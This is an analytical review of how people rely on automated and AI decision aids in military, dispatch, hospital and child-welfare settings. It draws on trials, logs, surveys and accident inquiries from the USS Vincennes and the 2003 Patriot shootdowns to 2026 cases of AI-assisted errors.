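Tiredness and deadlines affect people differently. Reichenbach (2011), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids in States of Sleep Loss*, tested people on a similar task during the day and again at night, after more than 20 hours awake. The tired participants checked the aid more carefully but did worse on a second task they had to do at the same time. They may have known they were impaired and made up for it where it mattered most. A nurse watching several patients at the end of a night shift may not be able to neglect any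 task.

Meyer's theory predicts that false alarms mainly weaken compliance (responding when an alarm sounds) and misses mainly weaken reliance (taking no action when it is silent). Dixon, Wickens and McCarley tested this in *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2007) by having 32 students do a tracking task while monitoring a second system with the help of an automated alarm.

Misses affected only reliance, as the theory predicts, but false alarms affected both reliance and compliance and did more harm to overall performance. One reason may be that a false alarm is hard to overlook, whereas people may never notice a miss. Making a ward monitor more sensitive to avoid misses could therefore lead nurses to respond less to its alarms and also to stop assuming that all is well when it is silent. The size of this effect in a hospital is unknown.

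### Cadets who ignored the labels

In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues in Australia measured what officer cadets did with a decision aid. They put 81 cadets in control of a simulated remote gun. Each cadet watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds in which an actor approached friendly soldiers while carrying a weapon, a camera or a phone. The cadets could shoot by clicking a mouse, but their orders allowed this only if they had positively identified hostile intent.

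Some clips had labels like those of object-recognition software, some correct and some wrong. Neither kind made a statistically significant difference to how often the cadets decided correctly. Dobos and colleagues point out that optimists and pessimists about military AI both assume soldiers will pay attention to it, and these cadets apparently did not.

Ignoring the labels was reasonable in this experiment, because as many scenarios had wrong labels as right ones and the briefing warned the cadets that labels could be inaccurate. The result is therefore little evidence of how soldiers would treat software that had been right for months. The experiment could also have missed a modest effect, since the margin of error was around ten percentage points in clips where a cadet was about as likely to be right as wrong.

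Still, the cadets could have used help. In the clearer clips of the first series, the published estimates imply that they decided correctly about 93% of the time when the actor carried a rifle but only about 29% of the time when the actor carried a camera, so they seem to have shot most of the people with cameras. Dobos and colleagues suggest that the cadets trusted their own eyes more than an unfamiliar technology. If so, that trust was often misplaced, and a reliable "camera" label could have prevented many of these shots.

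The filmed actors and firing order made the task closer to a soldier's work than a questionnaire would have been. But the cadets knew nobody would die, which may have made them quicker to shoot than they would be on a real patrol. They also knew every clip would require a decision about shooting, whereas a gunner on guard may watch for weeks without seeing a threat.

### Language models on the staff

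Military staffs usually have to find the relevant facts in a mass of reports before anyone can make a decision. Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025), in *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, tested whether AI helps with this. They gave 29 German soldiers 50 news articles and 30 minutes to answer questions about the 2017 poison gas attack on the Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun. About a third of the articles were unrelated to the attack.

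Fourteen of the soldiers used deepCOM, a tool with a language model that summarised the articles and used them to answer questions. The other 15 had only a keyword search. Nitzl and colleagues scored everyone's answers against those of seven experienced analysts, who had worked without the AI functions or a time limit.

The soldiers with AI scored higher overall, and their estimates of the likelihood of various claims were closer to the experts'. The clearest gains were on short factual questions, such as how many people had been injured. The groups did not differ significantly on questions that required a longer argument. The AI group made better judgements but was no more confident in them.

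Two questions had no positive answer. One was which other nations had taken part in the American air strike that followed the attack, and the correct answer was "none". The AI search got both wrong because it always found some passage that seemed to fit. This matters because commanders often need to know that there is no evidence of something. Nitzl and colleagues submitted their paper in 2024, so a newer model might do better.

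The soldiers had to name at least one source for each answer, but naming a source does not prove they read it. They rated the automatic summaries as the most useful function. Several stopped using a function that tagged people and places after noticing that it labelled some people as places. They could see those mistakes at a glance, unlike an omission in a summary.

Nitzl and colleagues also suggest that AI can save time, because the experts took an average of 3 hours and 49 minutes. The comparison is unfair because the soldiers had to stop after 30 minutes and did not match the experts' answers. The AI group's better scores within the same half hour are evidence that AI makes hurried analysts more productive, but they don't show how the deadline affected performance, since both groups had the same one.

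In exercises at the US Army War College, officers planned together, which is closer to how a staff works. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a July 2025 war game about the Pacific. One team had Donovan, a planning tool that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network, and asked it for a plan as soon as the rules allowed. The plan looked sound but ignored resource limits.

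The team took 30 minutes to notice the problem. Even then, one member defended the plan by saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf say this delayed the necessary changes and nearly made the team lose the game. They attribute it to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first proposal one sees. That is plausible, but a plan from a respected colonel might have had the same effect, and officers also overlook resource limits in their own plans.

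In another exercise that month, student strategists used Donovan while working out an American response to a Chinese cyberattack. Neither the students nor the AI's output mentioned Taiwan, which the instructor thought essential. The students might have overlooked it without AI too. Nothing in the scenario or the students' papers mentioned Taiwan, so the AI did not correct the omission. The students' final policy was far less aggressive than the AI's first recommendation, so they did not simply copy it.

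One omission by a model released in 2024 is too little evidence for Wilcox and Metcalf's conclusion that language models inherently cannot reason about unprecedented situations. They call their own observations anecdotal.

These exercises can still show effects that tests of individuals cannot, such as how one officer's deference slows down a whole team. But officers in a war game expect a crisis and know that nobody will die if the plan fails, so 30 minutes is a poor estimate of how long a real headquarters would take.

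A controlled exercise could separate anchoring from deference to AI. Researchers would give every team the same flawed plan, tell half of them that an AI wrote it and the other half that a staff officer did, and record when each team found the flaw. Suppose 60% of teams would find it within ten minutes if they thought an officer had written the plan, and 30% if they thought an AI had. Researchers would need about 40 teams in each group, or 400 officers in teams of five, to have an 80% chance of detecting even that large a difference.

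## Studies of systems in everyday use

*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports one of the few randomised trials of AI in live emergency work. From September 2018 to December 2019, software analysed calls to Copenhagen's ambulance service and estimated, second by second, how likely it was that someone's heart had stopped. When it detected a likely cardiac arrest, a random draw determined whether the dispatcher saw an alert. The trial tested whether these alerts helped dispatchers recognise cardiac arrests.

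The software was the better detector. It recognised 85.0% of the 1,110 arrests in the calls it processed, while dispatchers recognised 77.5%. But dispatchers who saw its alerts did hardly better than those who did not:

| Arrests that the software had flagged | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Number of arrests | 318 | 336 |
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 93.1% | 90.5% |
| Average time to recognition | 1.7 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
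| Dispatcher gave instructions for CPR | 64.8% | 61.9% |

None of these differences was statistically significant, mainly because dispatchers already recognised nine in ten of the arrests that the software flagged. Even if they had followed every alert, the rate could have risen by only 9.5 percentage points, and Blomberg and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a gain of ten. The data are consistent with anything from a loss of about two points to a gain of about seven.

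False alerts probably also played a part. About 82% of the alerts were false, and the software explained none of them, as *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* points out. Dispatchers missed 22 arrests even with the alert on their screens. Obeying every alert in both groups would have caught 54 more arrests but sent 1,519 more ambulances on false alarms, or 28 for each extra arrest. By the threshold rule, that is worthwhile if missing an arrest is more than 28 times as bad as sending an unneeded ambulance. It probably is, unless other patients urgently need those crews.

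### Choosing between waiting patients

A Swedish trial found a larger effect on what dispatchers did (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026, *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*). The trial covered moments when an ambulance became free and at least two low-priority patients were waiting for one. The dispatcher pressed a button to compare the patients. In about half of the cases, chosen at random, software then marked the patient it rated most at risk.

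Dispatchers sent the ambulance to the sickest patient in 68.3% of cases with the software and 62.5% without it, based on vital signs that staff measured later. Choosing at random would have been right in 55.7% of cases. The improvement is only just statistically significant (p = 0.047), and Spangler and colleagues warn that rerunning the procedure that fills in missing vital signs can change whether it is significant.

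The effect on behaviour is much clearer. Dispatchers chose the patient the software selected 80.9% of the time when they saw its mark and 54.0% when they did not, so the first figure alone would overstate the software's influence. Dispatchers followed the software about equally often when it indicated high confidence (81.7%) and low confidence (80.3%), although its high-confidence selections were right more often (78.5% against 67.4%).

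The Swedish dispatchers had asked for advice, and following it required no extra ambulance, since the ambulance would go to one of the patients in any case. In Copenhagen, the alert appeared during a call, and following it meant sending an ambulance and a physician. This may explain why the Swedish dispatchers followed the software while those in Copenhagen mostly carried on as before. Some Swedish dispatchers seem to have repeated the comparison when the software's answer was hidden. The researchers discarded 350 comparisons because no ambulance had left before the next one, and 200 of these had first been assigned to the group without advice.

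The trial lasted 46 months, long enough for habits to change. Spangler and colleagues found no clear trend, but their best estimate was that the odds of a dispatcher following the software fell by about 2% a month (p = 0.07). At that rate, a dispatcher who initially followed it 87% of the time would follow it about 73% of the time after 46 months. A substantial decline therefore cannot be ruled out, but there is no sign that dispatchers followed the software more often as time went on.

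Patients may benefit from AI triage in emergency departments too. Boğa (2026), in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management*, randomised 18,000 patients to AI-supported triage or one of two conventional methods. Complications affected 4.4% of patients in the AI group and 10.3% in the group triaged by the Manchester system, a standard set of rules, and the odds of dying in the department were 61% lower with AI. Such a large effect needs confirmation elsewhere. Patient outcomes also do not show whether nurses followed the AI, corrected it or did both. Evidence from live dispatch remains limited, and Lee, Kim and Chang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, call for more real-world evaluation before centres adopt such systems routinely.

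### Sepsis alerts on hospital wards

Hospitals count responses to alerts in ways that are hard to compare. The most common kind of alert is a pop-up that staff must acknowledge before continuing, according to *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows*. The log records the same click whether the doctor who closes it has examined the patient, is about to, or just wants to finish writing a prescription. Other systems put the score on a dashboard, where nobody has to respond.

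TREWS, a sepsis warning system in use at five American hospitals, prompts clinicians to record whether they agree with an alert. Katharine Henry and colleagues reported in 2022 that clinicians evaluated 89% of its alerts and confirmed 38% of those they evaluated. Many sepsis alerts are false, as in the tests of Epic's model, so the remaining 62% does not measure under-reliance.

A companion study by Roy Adams and colleagues examined patients with sepsis who had an alert before they received antibiotics. Those whose clinician confirmed the alert within three hours had a death rate 3.3 percentage points lower than the rest, after adjustment for how ill they were. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence for Early Sepsis Prediction Using Dynamic Clinical Data*, a review, interprets such results as a sign that the benefit may depend heavily on a prompt response. But prompt confirmation may be more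 common on well-staffed wards, or for patients whose sepsis is easy to recognise and treat. Such patients might have done better than the rest even without an alert.

Alerts also tend to come when they are least needed. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, 13.6% of the scores calculated in a patient's first two hours were high enough to trigger an alert, compared with 1.7% to 2.9% later. A doctor is often examining the patient in those first hours anyway, so a doctor who ignores an alert may simply be treating the infection already.

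Deaths sometimes fall after a hospital introduces alerts. According to the review *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, automated screening contributed to lower sepsis mortality at a 255-bed community hospital. Hospitals often train staff in sepsis care when they install such a system, so comparing the years before and after cannot separate the effect of the system from that of the training.

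### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a software fault showed child-protection workers false risk scores, which researchers could not ethically do to study the effects. Such an event is called a natural experiment because it changes conditions for some cases and not others, much as a researcher would.

Workers on the county's hotline decide whether to investigate reports of child abuse or neglect. From August 2016, software gave most reports a score from 1 to 20, based on records such as earlier welfare cases and criminal history. If the score for the risk of a child being removed from home was 18 or higher, the software flagged the report as a "mandatory" investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to reject it. The county later found that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, as if a family had no history. In *A Case for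 Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores workers had seen and the decisions they had made.

The software influenced decisions. Workers investigated about 45% of reports both before and after its introduction, but the share rose from 58% to 71% among cases whose correct scores put them in the mandatory group. Workers did not follow the software automatically, though. They investigated 66% of the cases that the screen showed as mandatory, and 57% of those flagged by mistake.

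Workers compensated even better for scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they sent almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher for investigation, and about 30% of the others. Social workers who then visited the families opened a case for more than half of the first group and 15% of the second. This suggests that the hotline workers had identified families who needed help, and had not merely matched the correct scores, which they could not see.

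De-Arteaga and colleagues think two conditions made this possible. Workers could still hear the caller's account and open the original records, which showed the history that the score had missed. They had also learned to make these decisions before the software existed. A worker could have corrected a score without noticing that it was wrong, for example by reading the file, seeing three earlier cases and deciding to investigate.

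The fault was easier to catch than some others would be, because it affected the score and left the records intact. If the records had been wrong, the workers and the software would have relied on the same incorrect information. Some of the "wrong" scores may also have been right at the time, since details such as the identity of the alleged abuser could change before the recalculation. The result provides little evidence about workers hired later, who may never have learned to judge a case without a score.

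### What clinicians do with AI drafts

Logs of AI-written text mostly record edits, because software can easily compare a draft with the version a clinician signs. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians changed a median of 9.0% of the words in notes an AI had drafted from their consultations. They signed 14.9% of 960 notes unchanged. Individual physicians' averages ranged from 1.9% of words changed to 69.3%.

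Clinicians who leave AI-drafted notes almost unedited seem to be rare. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) tracked how 207 clinicians changed everyday and medical terms in such notes. Of these, 175 edited moderately, 28 edited heavily, and four changed almost nothing. A hospital that looked only at the average amount of editing would miss those four, who may be the ones it most needs to find.

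The types of edits clinicians make are more informative than the amount of editing. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* counted 855 replacements, 556 insertions and 393 deletions by 73 clinicians in 200 AI-drafted notes. Some insertions presumably restored something the AI had left out. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) found that when clinicians replaced part of a draft, they added words of uncertainty more often than they removed them. This fits the audits in which AI summaries stated possibilities as facts, and it shows that at least some clinicians notice this.

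Still, how much doctors edit a draft is a poor measure of how carefully they check it. A doctor can read every line of a good draft and change nothing, or rewrite the opening to suit their style and miss a wrong dose at the end. Editors also change text written by people. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, a study conducted outside live care, they changed 31.5% of the average AI summary and 44.8% of the average physician-written summary.

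Edit logs also leave out everyone who avoids the tool. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* reports that 166 of 329 clinicians in an emergency department network used an AI scribe, and that its notes made up 8.6% of the total. If clinicians use the scribe mainly for simple cases, a low editing rate is weak evidence of how it would perform on hard ones.

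A log of opened sources would be more useful when a doctor does not know the patient and cannot check the summary against memory. Scout, a tool at Duke University's hospitals, searches a patient's record and links each claim to the passage behind it. *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout* (Gao, Balu and colleagues) reports 6,641 queries from just over 200 users in the last months of 2025, and 54% of the queries were for summaries or general chart review. It does not report how often anyone opened a link.

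Stanford's ChatEHR answers questions about patient records. In June 2025, when its pilot was ending, Stanford University (2025) reported that links from its answers to the record were still in development. By July 2026 it had more than 3,400 active users and 150,000 sessions, according to its developers at Shah Lab. Figures like these show that staff find the tools useful, but they don't measure how often staff check the answers against the record. No published log seems to cover the same clinicians for long enough to show whether they open fewer sources over time.

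### What officers and clinicians say

In *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, 56 healthcare professionals who regularly used generative AI for documentation said they verified an average of 70.3% of its outputs line by line. Almost two thirds had encountered at least one clinically relevant error. Those who trusted the AI more checked less, which is reasonable if their trust comes from experience with accurate output, but dangerous if they have never checked it.

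Nobody compared the survey answers with a log, and people's memory of what they checked can be unreliable, as it was for the pilots in the flight simulator. Physicians signed 14.9% of notes unchanged, but that does not contradict the survey, since some of those notes may have needed no correction.

Users can also misjudge how well they work with AI. In the trial by Gao and colleagues, 20 clinicians and other staff each completed ten chart-review tasks, half with Scout and half without. With Scout, they took 38% less time but felt slightly less successful. Senior physicians who did not know which answers came from Scout found them about as accurate as those produced without it, and more complete.

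Surveys and logs agree more closely about workload. *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology to Assist With Documentation Burden* combined both for the same clinicians and found that they wrote notes more efficiently and felt less mental strain. Some clinicians considered the editing trivial, while others gave it as a reason to stop using the tool. In *The Daily Dose* (2026), 27% of radiation oncology clinicians who received AI patient summaries by email estimated that they saved at least ten minutes a day. Doctors also save time when they stop checking, so the savings could reflect either good or bad use.

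*Perceptions and attitudes of emergency department nurses toward artificial intelligence applications* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 emergency nurses, who said that AI triage reduced the pressure of work but were unsure where its role should end. In *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface* (Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman, 2026), 46 clinicians saw summaries in which they could click any sentence to open its source, and they rated the design 86 out of 100 for usability. The charts were fictional, two of the researchers work for the company behind the tool, and the study does not report how often the clinicians clicked.

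Senior American officers say their trust in a military AI system depends on what it does. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports a conjoint experiment conducted in October 2023 with officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. In this kind of survey, people rate invented products whose features vary at random, so the researcher can estimate each feature's effect. The officers rated nine military AI systems in a fictional war, and Lushenko converted their trust to a scale from 0 to 1.

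The number of civilian deaths affected trust most. Trust was 0.31 lower when a system caused the most deaths than when it caused two or fewer. It was 0.11 higher for maximum than for moderate precision, and 0.09 higher with international regulation than with none. Fully autonomous systems were trusted less, by 0.09, than those that shared control with a person. Whether China or an ally also had the system made no clear difference. One officer wrote that they would never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is.

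Lushenko argues that these results contradict the idea that soldiers defer uncritically to machines. The results support a weaker conclusion, that officers do not approve of such deference. The survey gave officers each system's precision and the number of people it had killed, but an officer reading a report on duty knows neither. The Swedish dispatchers did see their software's confidence level, and followed it just as often when confidence was low. Dispatchers do a different job from officers, but the contrast is a reason not to predict reliance from stated principles.

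The effect of requiring a person to approve each decision depends on what that person does in practice. Kahn (2025) argues in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* that putting a human in front of a machine can create a false sense of security. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses gave Congress a similar warning about AI targeting in September 2026. Kahn also describes a case where more human control would be less safe. The US Navy tells F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch because the computer flies the launch more safely.

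### Errors that nobody reports

Hospitals often learn about an AI's mistakes from the people who use it. In *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records*, staff used a language model for summaries 142 times and reported made-up information once. The audit of GPT-4's emergency summaries found made-up information in 42% of them. The models and tasks differed, so the true rate in the hospital may have been much lower than 42%, but the staff reports alone do not establish that.

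Ranking hospitals by complaints can put them in the wrong order. Suppose two hospitals each receive 100 summaries with a serious error. Staff at the first check carefully and report 60 of them, while staff at the second check less carefully and report 10. The second hospital seems to have the better AI, and its managers may decide that staff can safely check even less.

Denmark keeps a registry of cardiac arrests that is independent of both the software and the dispatcher, so Blomberg and colleagues could count the 22 arrests that dispatchers missed. No registry lists the allergies that summaries leave out. To estimate how many errors its staff miss, a hospital has to compare a random sample of signed summaries with the full records, including those that nobody complained about.

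## Investigations of accidents and near misses

After an accident, investigators know that something went wrong and can work back through recordings, logs and interviews to find out where. A hospital that waits for its staff to report faulty summaries has no known failure to work back from. The evidence in the five cases below ranges from a warship's second-by-second data to a single news story citing unnamed sources.

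### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The Airbus was on a short flight to Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iranian fighters also used. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry, which the US Department of Defense published as *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988).

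The ship's Aegis system, which combines a long-range radar with computers, displays and missiles, tracked the airliner from 47 nautical miles (87 km) away and recorded a steady climb. It also recorded replies from the airliner's transponder, a device that answers radio queries with a code. The airliner replied only in Mode III, which both civil and military aircraft use, and not in Mode II, which is for military aircraft.

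The crew wrongly told their captain, William Rogers, first that the aircraft was an Iranian F-14 fighter and later that it was descending towards the ship.

The F-14 label probably came from a real signal that the crew attached to the wrong aircraft. The identification supervisor queried transponders with a separate device that accepted replies only from a chosen area. He pointed it at the airliner at take-off, but the area did not move with the target, so the device covered the airfield for almost 90 seconds. It displayed a Mode II code that American intelligence had linked to Iranian F-14s, and an operator then added the label "F-14" to the large screen that the captain used. Fogarty concluded that a military aircraft on the ground could have sent the code, because atmospheric conditions that day carried radio signals unusually far.

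The altitude reports are harder to explain. They were correct until the airliner was about 15 nautical miles away. Then the tactical information coordinator, who passed on details of aircraft over an internal voice circuit, began to report a descent. Other operators later remembered altitudes that differed widely from the recorded ones:

| Distance from the ship (nautical miles) | Altitude in the ship's data (feet) | Altitude an operator remembered (feet) |
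|---|---|---|
| 25 | 8,400 | 12,000 |
| 15 | 11,000 | 7,700 |
| 10 | 12,950 | 7,800 |

The airliner passed 7,800 feet on its way down, 33 seconds after the first missile hit it. Fogarty concluded that one supervisor had mistakenly remembered this reading as coming earlier.

A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist suggested that the coordinator had experienced "scenario fulfillment", meaning that under stress, and certain he was watching an attack, he had unconsciously distorted the data to fit that belief. Fogarty also considered a simpler mistake. The coordinator may have called out the falling distance and been heard as giving the altitude, or he may have mixed up the two numbers himself.

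*The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018) gives another explanation. Vincennes first gave the airliner the track number 4474, then switched to 4131, the number that another American ship, USS Sides, was using. According to Cox, who directed the Navy's historical office, the computer reassigned 4474 to an American jet that was descending towards its aircraft carrier. In his account, when Rogers asked about 4474, he received accurate information about the jet instead of the airliner. The 1988 report describes no such exchange, although its public version has many deletions. It records that an operator selected 4474 for five seconds about two minutes before the launch. The aircraft with that number was 110 nautical miles away and flying at 448 knots, close to the 450 knots in Cox's account.

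Fogarty ruled out two aircraft having shared the number 4131, but someone could still have asked a question using the old number. Cox's explanation is therefore possible, but it does not explain why the coordinator kept reporting a descent when his own display showed the airliner's altitude.

Anyone at a console could have checked the report that the airliner was descending. The consoles showed altitude as a number, so telling a climb from a descent took two readings, but the airliner was climbing fast enough that readings ten seconds apart would have differed by about 300 feet. The large screens could not show altitude at all. Rogers's air-defence adviser had the number on the console in front of him but did not look at it. "I had no reason to doubt them," he testified about his colleagues. Three other crew members supported the report of a descent, but Admiral William Crowe, chairman of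 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted that they might not have reached this view independently. If they had not, their agreement added little evidence, just as a summary that repeats a scanner's alert adds little to the alert.

Some people identified the aircraft correctly. One officer on Vincennes jumped up and suggested it might be a commercial flight, and Rogers raised his hand in acknowledgment. On USS Sides, about 18 nautical miles away, specialists had correctly read the airliner's transponder code, according to the US Naval Institute. The captain of Sides also judged the aircraft harmless. Cox writes that the captain did not pass this on because he assumed Vincennes, with its more advanced radar, had a better picture.

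The crew also treated the airliner's silence as a sign of hostility. By Cox's count, Vincennes broadcast seven warnings on the military distress frequency and three on the international one, but none on air traffic control frequencies. Fogarty thought the pilot was probably too busy with the climb and air traffic control to monitor the international distress frequency. If an airliner is nearly as likely as a fighter to leave a warning unanswered, silence is weak evidence that an aircraft is a fighter.

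About seven minutes passed between the first detection and the decision to fire. Rogers knew of the aircraft for about 3 minutes 40 seconds of that time, and he heard that it was descending only 20 to 30 seconds before he decided. He had planned to fire at 20 nautical miles but held back, partly because the ship had detected no radar signals from a fighter.

The consoles showed the correct altitude, but the spoken reports that reached the captain did not match it. Senior officers disagreed about how much this mattered. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, thought the last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Crowe thought this report alone probably did not decide the matter, since an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked. The recordings cannot show what Rogers would have done if he had heard the true altitude.

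The data from Aegis fitted an airliner on a normal climb, but the system did not identify the aircraft. It could not identify types of aircraft, and its radar operators could not even tell a large aircraft from a small one. Iranian military aircraft also used Mode III codes and sometimes followed civil air routes. A common account nevertheless blames the crew for rejecting the computer's conclusion. Kahn and colleagues present the case as algorithm aversion and write that Aegis "correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner", and an account published by EBSCO states that the transponder system reported a commercial airliner. The investigation contradicts both. Fogarty did find that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data. The crew's mistake was to trust one another's reports without checking them against the screen.

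There is unusually good evidence of what the ship's systems recorded, but weaker evidence of what people saw. Analysts recovered the radar tracks and many of the operators' button presses, but not the display data from the stations of Rogers and his two main advisers. Fogarty had no access to the airliner's flight recorders, and he was a senior officer in the command whose forces had fired the missiles. Cox writes that the Navy initially withheld some details, including that Vincennes had entered Iranian waters.

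### Patriot batteries, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three crew members. The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. The second was an American F/A-18 flown by Nathan White, who was returning to his aircraft carrier on 2 April, according to The Register (2004).

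In the first case, the Patriot's radar correctly detected an aircraft descending to land, but the software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmitters and would have threatened the battery itself. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* summarises a British board of inquiry's finding that the Patriot's classification criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, which made them broad enough to include a jet coming in to land. The board thought the criteria should have been narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

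The missile battery's crew queried the Tornado's transponder to check the classification, but got no reply. FlightGlobal (2004) reported that the transponder had probably lost power, although it seemed to the Tornado's crew to be working. The missile battery also lacked its own communications equipment, so its crew knew little about what other units could see.

The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. According to the board, if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But waiting would have seemed dangerous, because a real anti-radiation missile would have been coming straight at them.

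The classification failed first, and the silent transponder then removed the main safeguard. Caplin (2004), the defence minister who presented the findings to Parliament, named the misidentification as the immediate cause but added that "no single cause was to blame". It is not clear that the crew over-relied on the software, meaning that they followed it when they could have known better. They had a missile symbol on the screen, no reply from the transponder and little other information. Their commanders and the system's designers had more time to notice that the criteria did not suit this war.

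The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, examined both shootdowns. In the second, the software had classified an aircraft as a ballistic missile. The board found that the Patriot operated largely automatically and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. This made sense for a heavy missile attack, when operators might have no time to check each target. But in 30 days of war, Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

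With so few missiles among so many aircraft, even a low error rate produces many false warnings. If the software recognised all nine missiles and misclassified one friendly sortie in 1,000, it would give 41 false missile warnings, and only 18% of its warnings would be true. At one in 10,000, about 69% would be true. For anti-radiation missiles, the share of true warnings may have been zero, since the board's summary mentions no Iraqi attack with one.

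The transponder system had also performed badly in many training exercises before the war, so the Tornado's missing reply was weaker evidence that it was hostile than the crew may have thought. The board was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed the system.

Both inquiries had access to official records, but the public has seen only summaries. The Defense Science Board's full report is classified, and according to its summary, there was often too little data to establish the exact causes. The British account gives more detail about the Tornado, although the crew that fired on it was American.

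### The crisp packet in Baltimore County, 2025

On the evening of 20 October 2025, a security camera at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, filmed a 16-year-old student holding a crisp packet as he sat outside with friends after football practice. Gun-detection software from Omnilert flagged the image as a possible gun. Omnilert said its reviewers looked at the image and passed the alert to the school system's safety staff within seconds.

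The safety staff checked the image and, according to the principal's letter to families, found no weapon and cancelled the alert. But the principal, who reportedly did not know about the cancellation, told the school's police officer about the alert, who called the local precinct. Police arrived with guns drawn, handcuffed the student and searched him, but found no weapon.

By the time the police searched the student, the safety staff therefore knew there was no gun. The principal knew about the alert but apparently did not know it had been canceled, and the police knew only that the school had reported a possible gun. The public accounts give the order of these steps but not their exact times. The student recalled that the police came about 20 minutes after he finished eating. If so, the principal and the safety staff probably had time for a phone call.

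The software gave a false alarm, but the cancellation was what failed. A cancellation has to reach everyone who has heard the alert, which can spread from person to person without anyone planning it. Omnilert said that the process had "functioned as intended", because the software is meant to send doubtful images to people for checking. That is a fair description of the first few seconds, but not of what happened next. A school that buys such a system also needs a way to recall an alert.

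The case also shows the limits of having a person check the software's output. One group of reviewers let the false alarm through, a second group caught it, and armed police still came. These facts come mainly from the school system, the company, the police and the student. Their accounts broadly agree on the order of events, but each of the three organisations had a reason to describe its own part as correct.

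### The Chinese ship, 2026

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes a false intelligence report that circulated across the US military in the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran. The report stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme, and the military began to plan a response.

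According to CNN, the error began when an analyst used a chatbot that misidentified the ship's cargo. The analyst's team then used AI to format the finding as an intelligence report. The military prepared to intercept the ship but called off the operation shortly before boarding it.

The misidentification was the first failure, but the formatting may have made it harder to catch. A chatbot's answer that looks unchecked in a chat window looks like an analyst's checked work under the standard headings of an intelligence report. The second use of AI added no evidence about the cargo. Readers could have caught the error by asking for the original cargo information and a second opinion from someone who had not seen the chatbot's answer.

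Such a finding also needs more checking than most, because parts for nuclear weapons are so rare among cargoes that most warnings from even an accurate chatbot could be false. An analyst who had used the chatbot on hundreds of ordinary cargoes without noticing a mistake could still be badly misled by its first warning.

This case has the weakest evidence of the five, because CNN's account relies on unnamed sources. People who leak a story may know only part of it, and they may want to discourage the use of AI or embarrass a rival office. Still, a near miss can be more informative than an accident, because it shows that something stopped the error in time. A published inquiry could establish whether the error was caught by a routine check or because one officer had doubts.

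### The school in Minab, 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, US missiles struck the Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times.

The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound. Satellite images showed that it was later walled off and given its own entrance. In 2019 an American analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. The Los Angeles Times found that this tool was not connected to the official target database and that the note never reached the commanders, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

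Commanders instead received a record that still described the building as a military facility. The US military's main target database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule. ARY News' *Pentagon initial report holds US military responsible for Iran school attack* (2026), citing the New York Times, adds that US Central Command calculated the strike coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency.

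The age of the imagery does not fully explain the mistake. The New York Times reported that the imagery was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019, but the wall and separate entrance had been there since 2016. If both dates are right, the imagery already showed a site that no longer matched its label, and someone either did not compare the two or did not see the difference. Newer imagery under the old label might have misled people in the same way.

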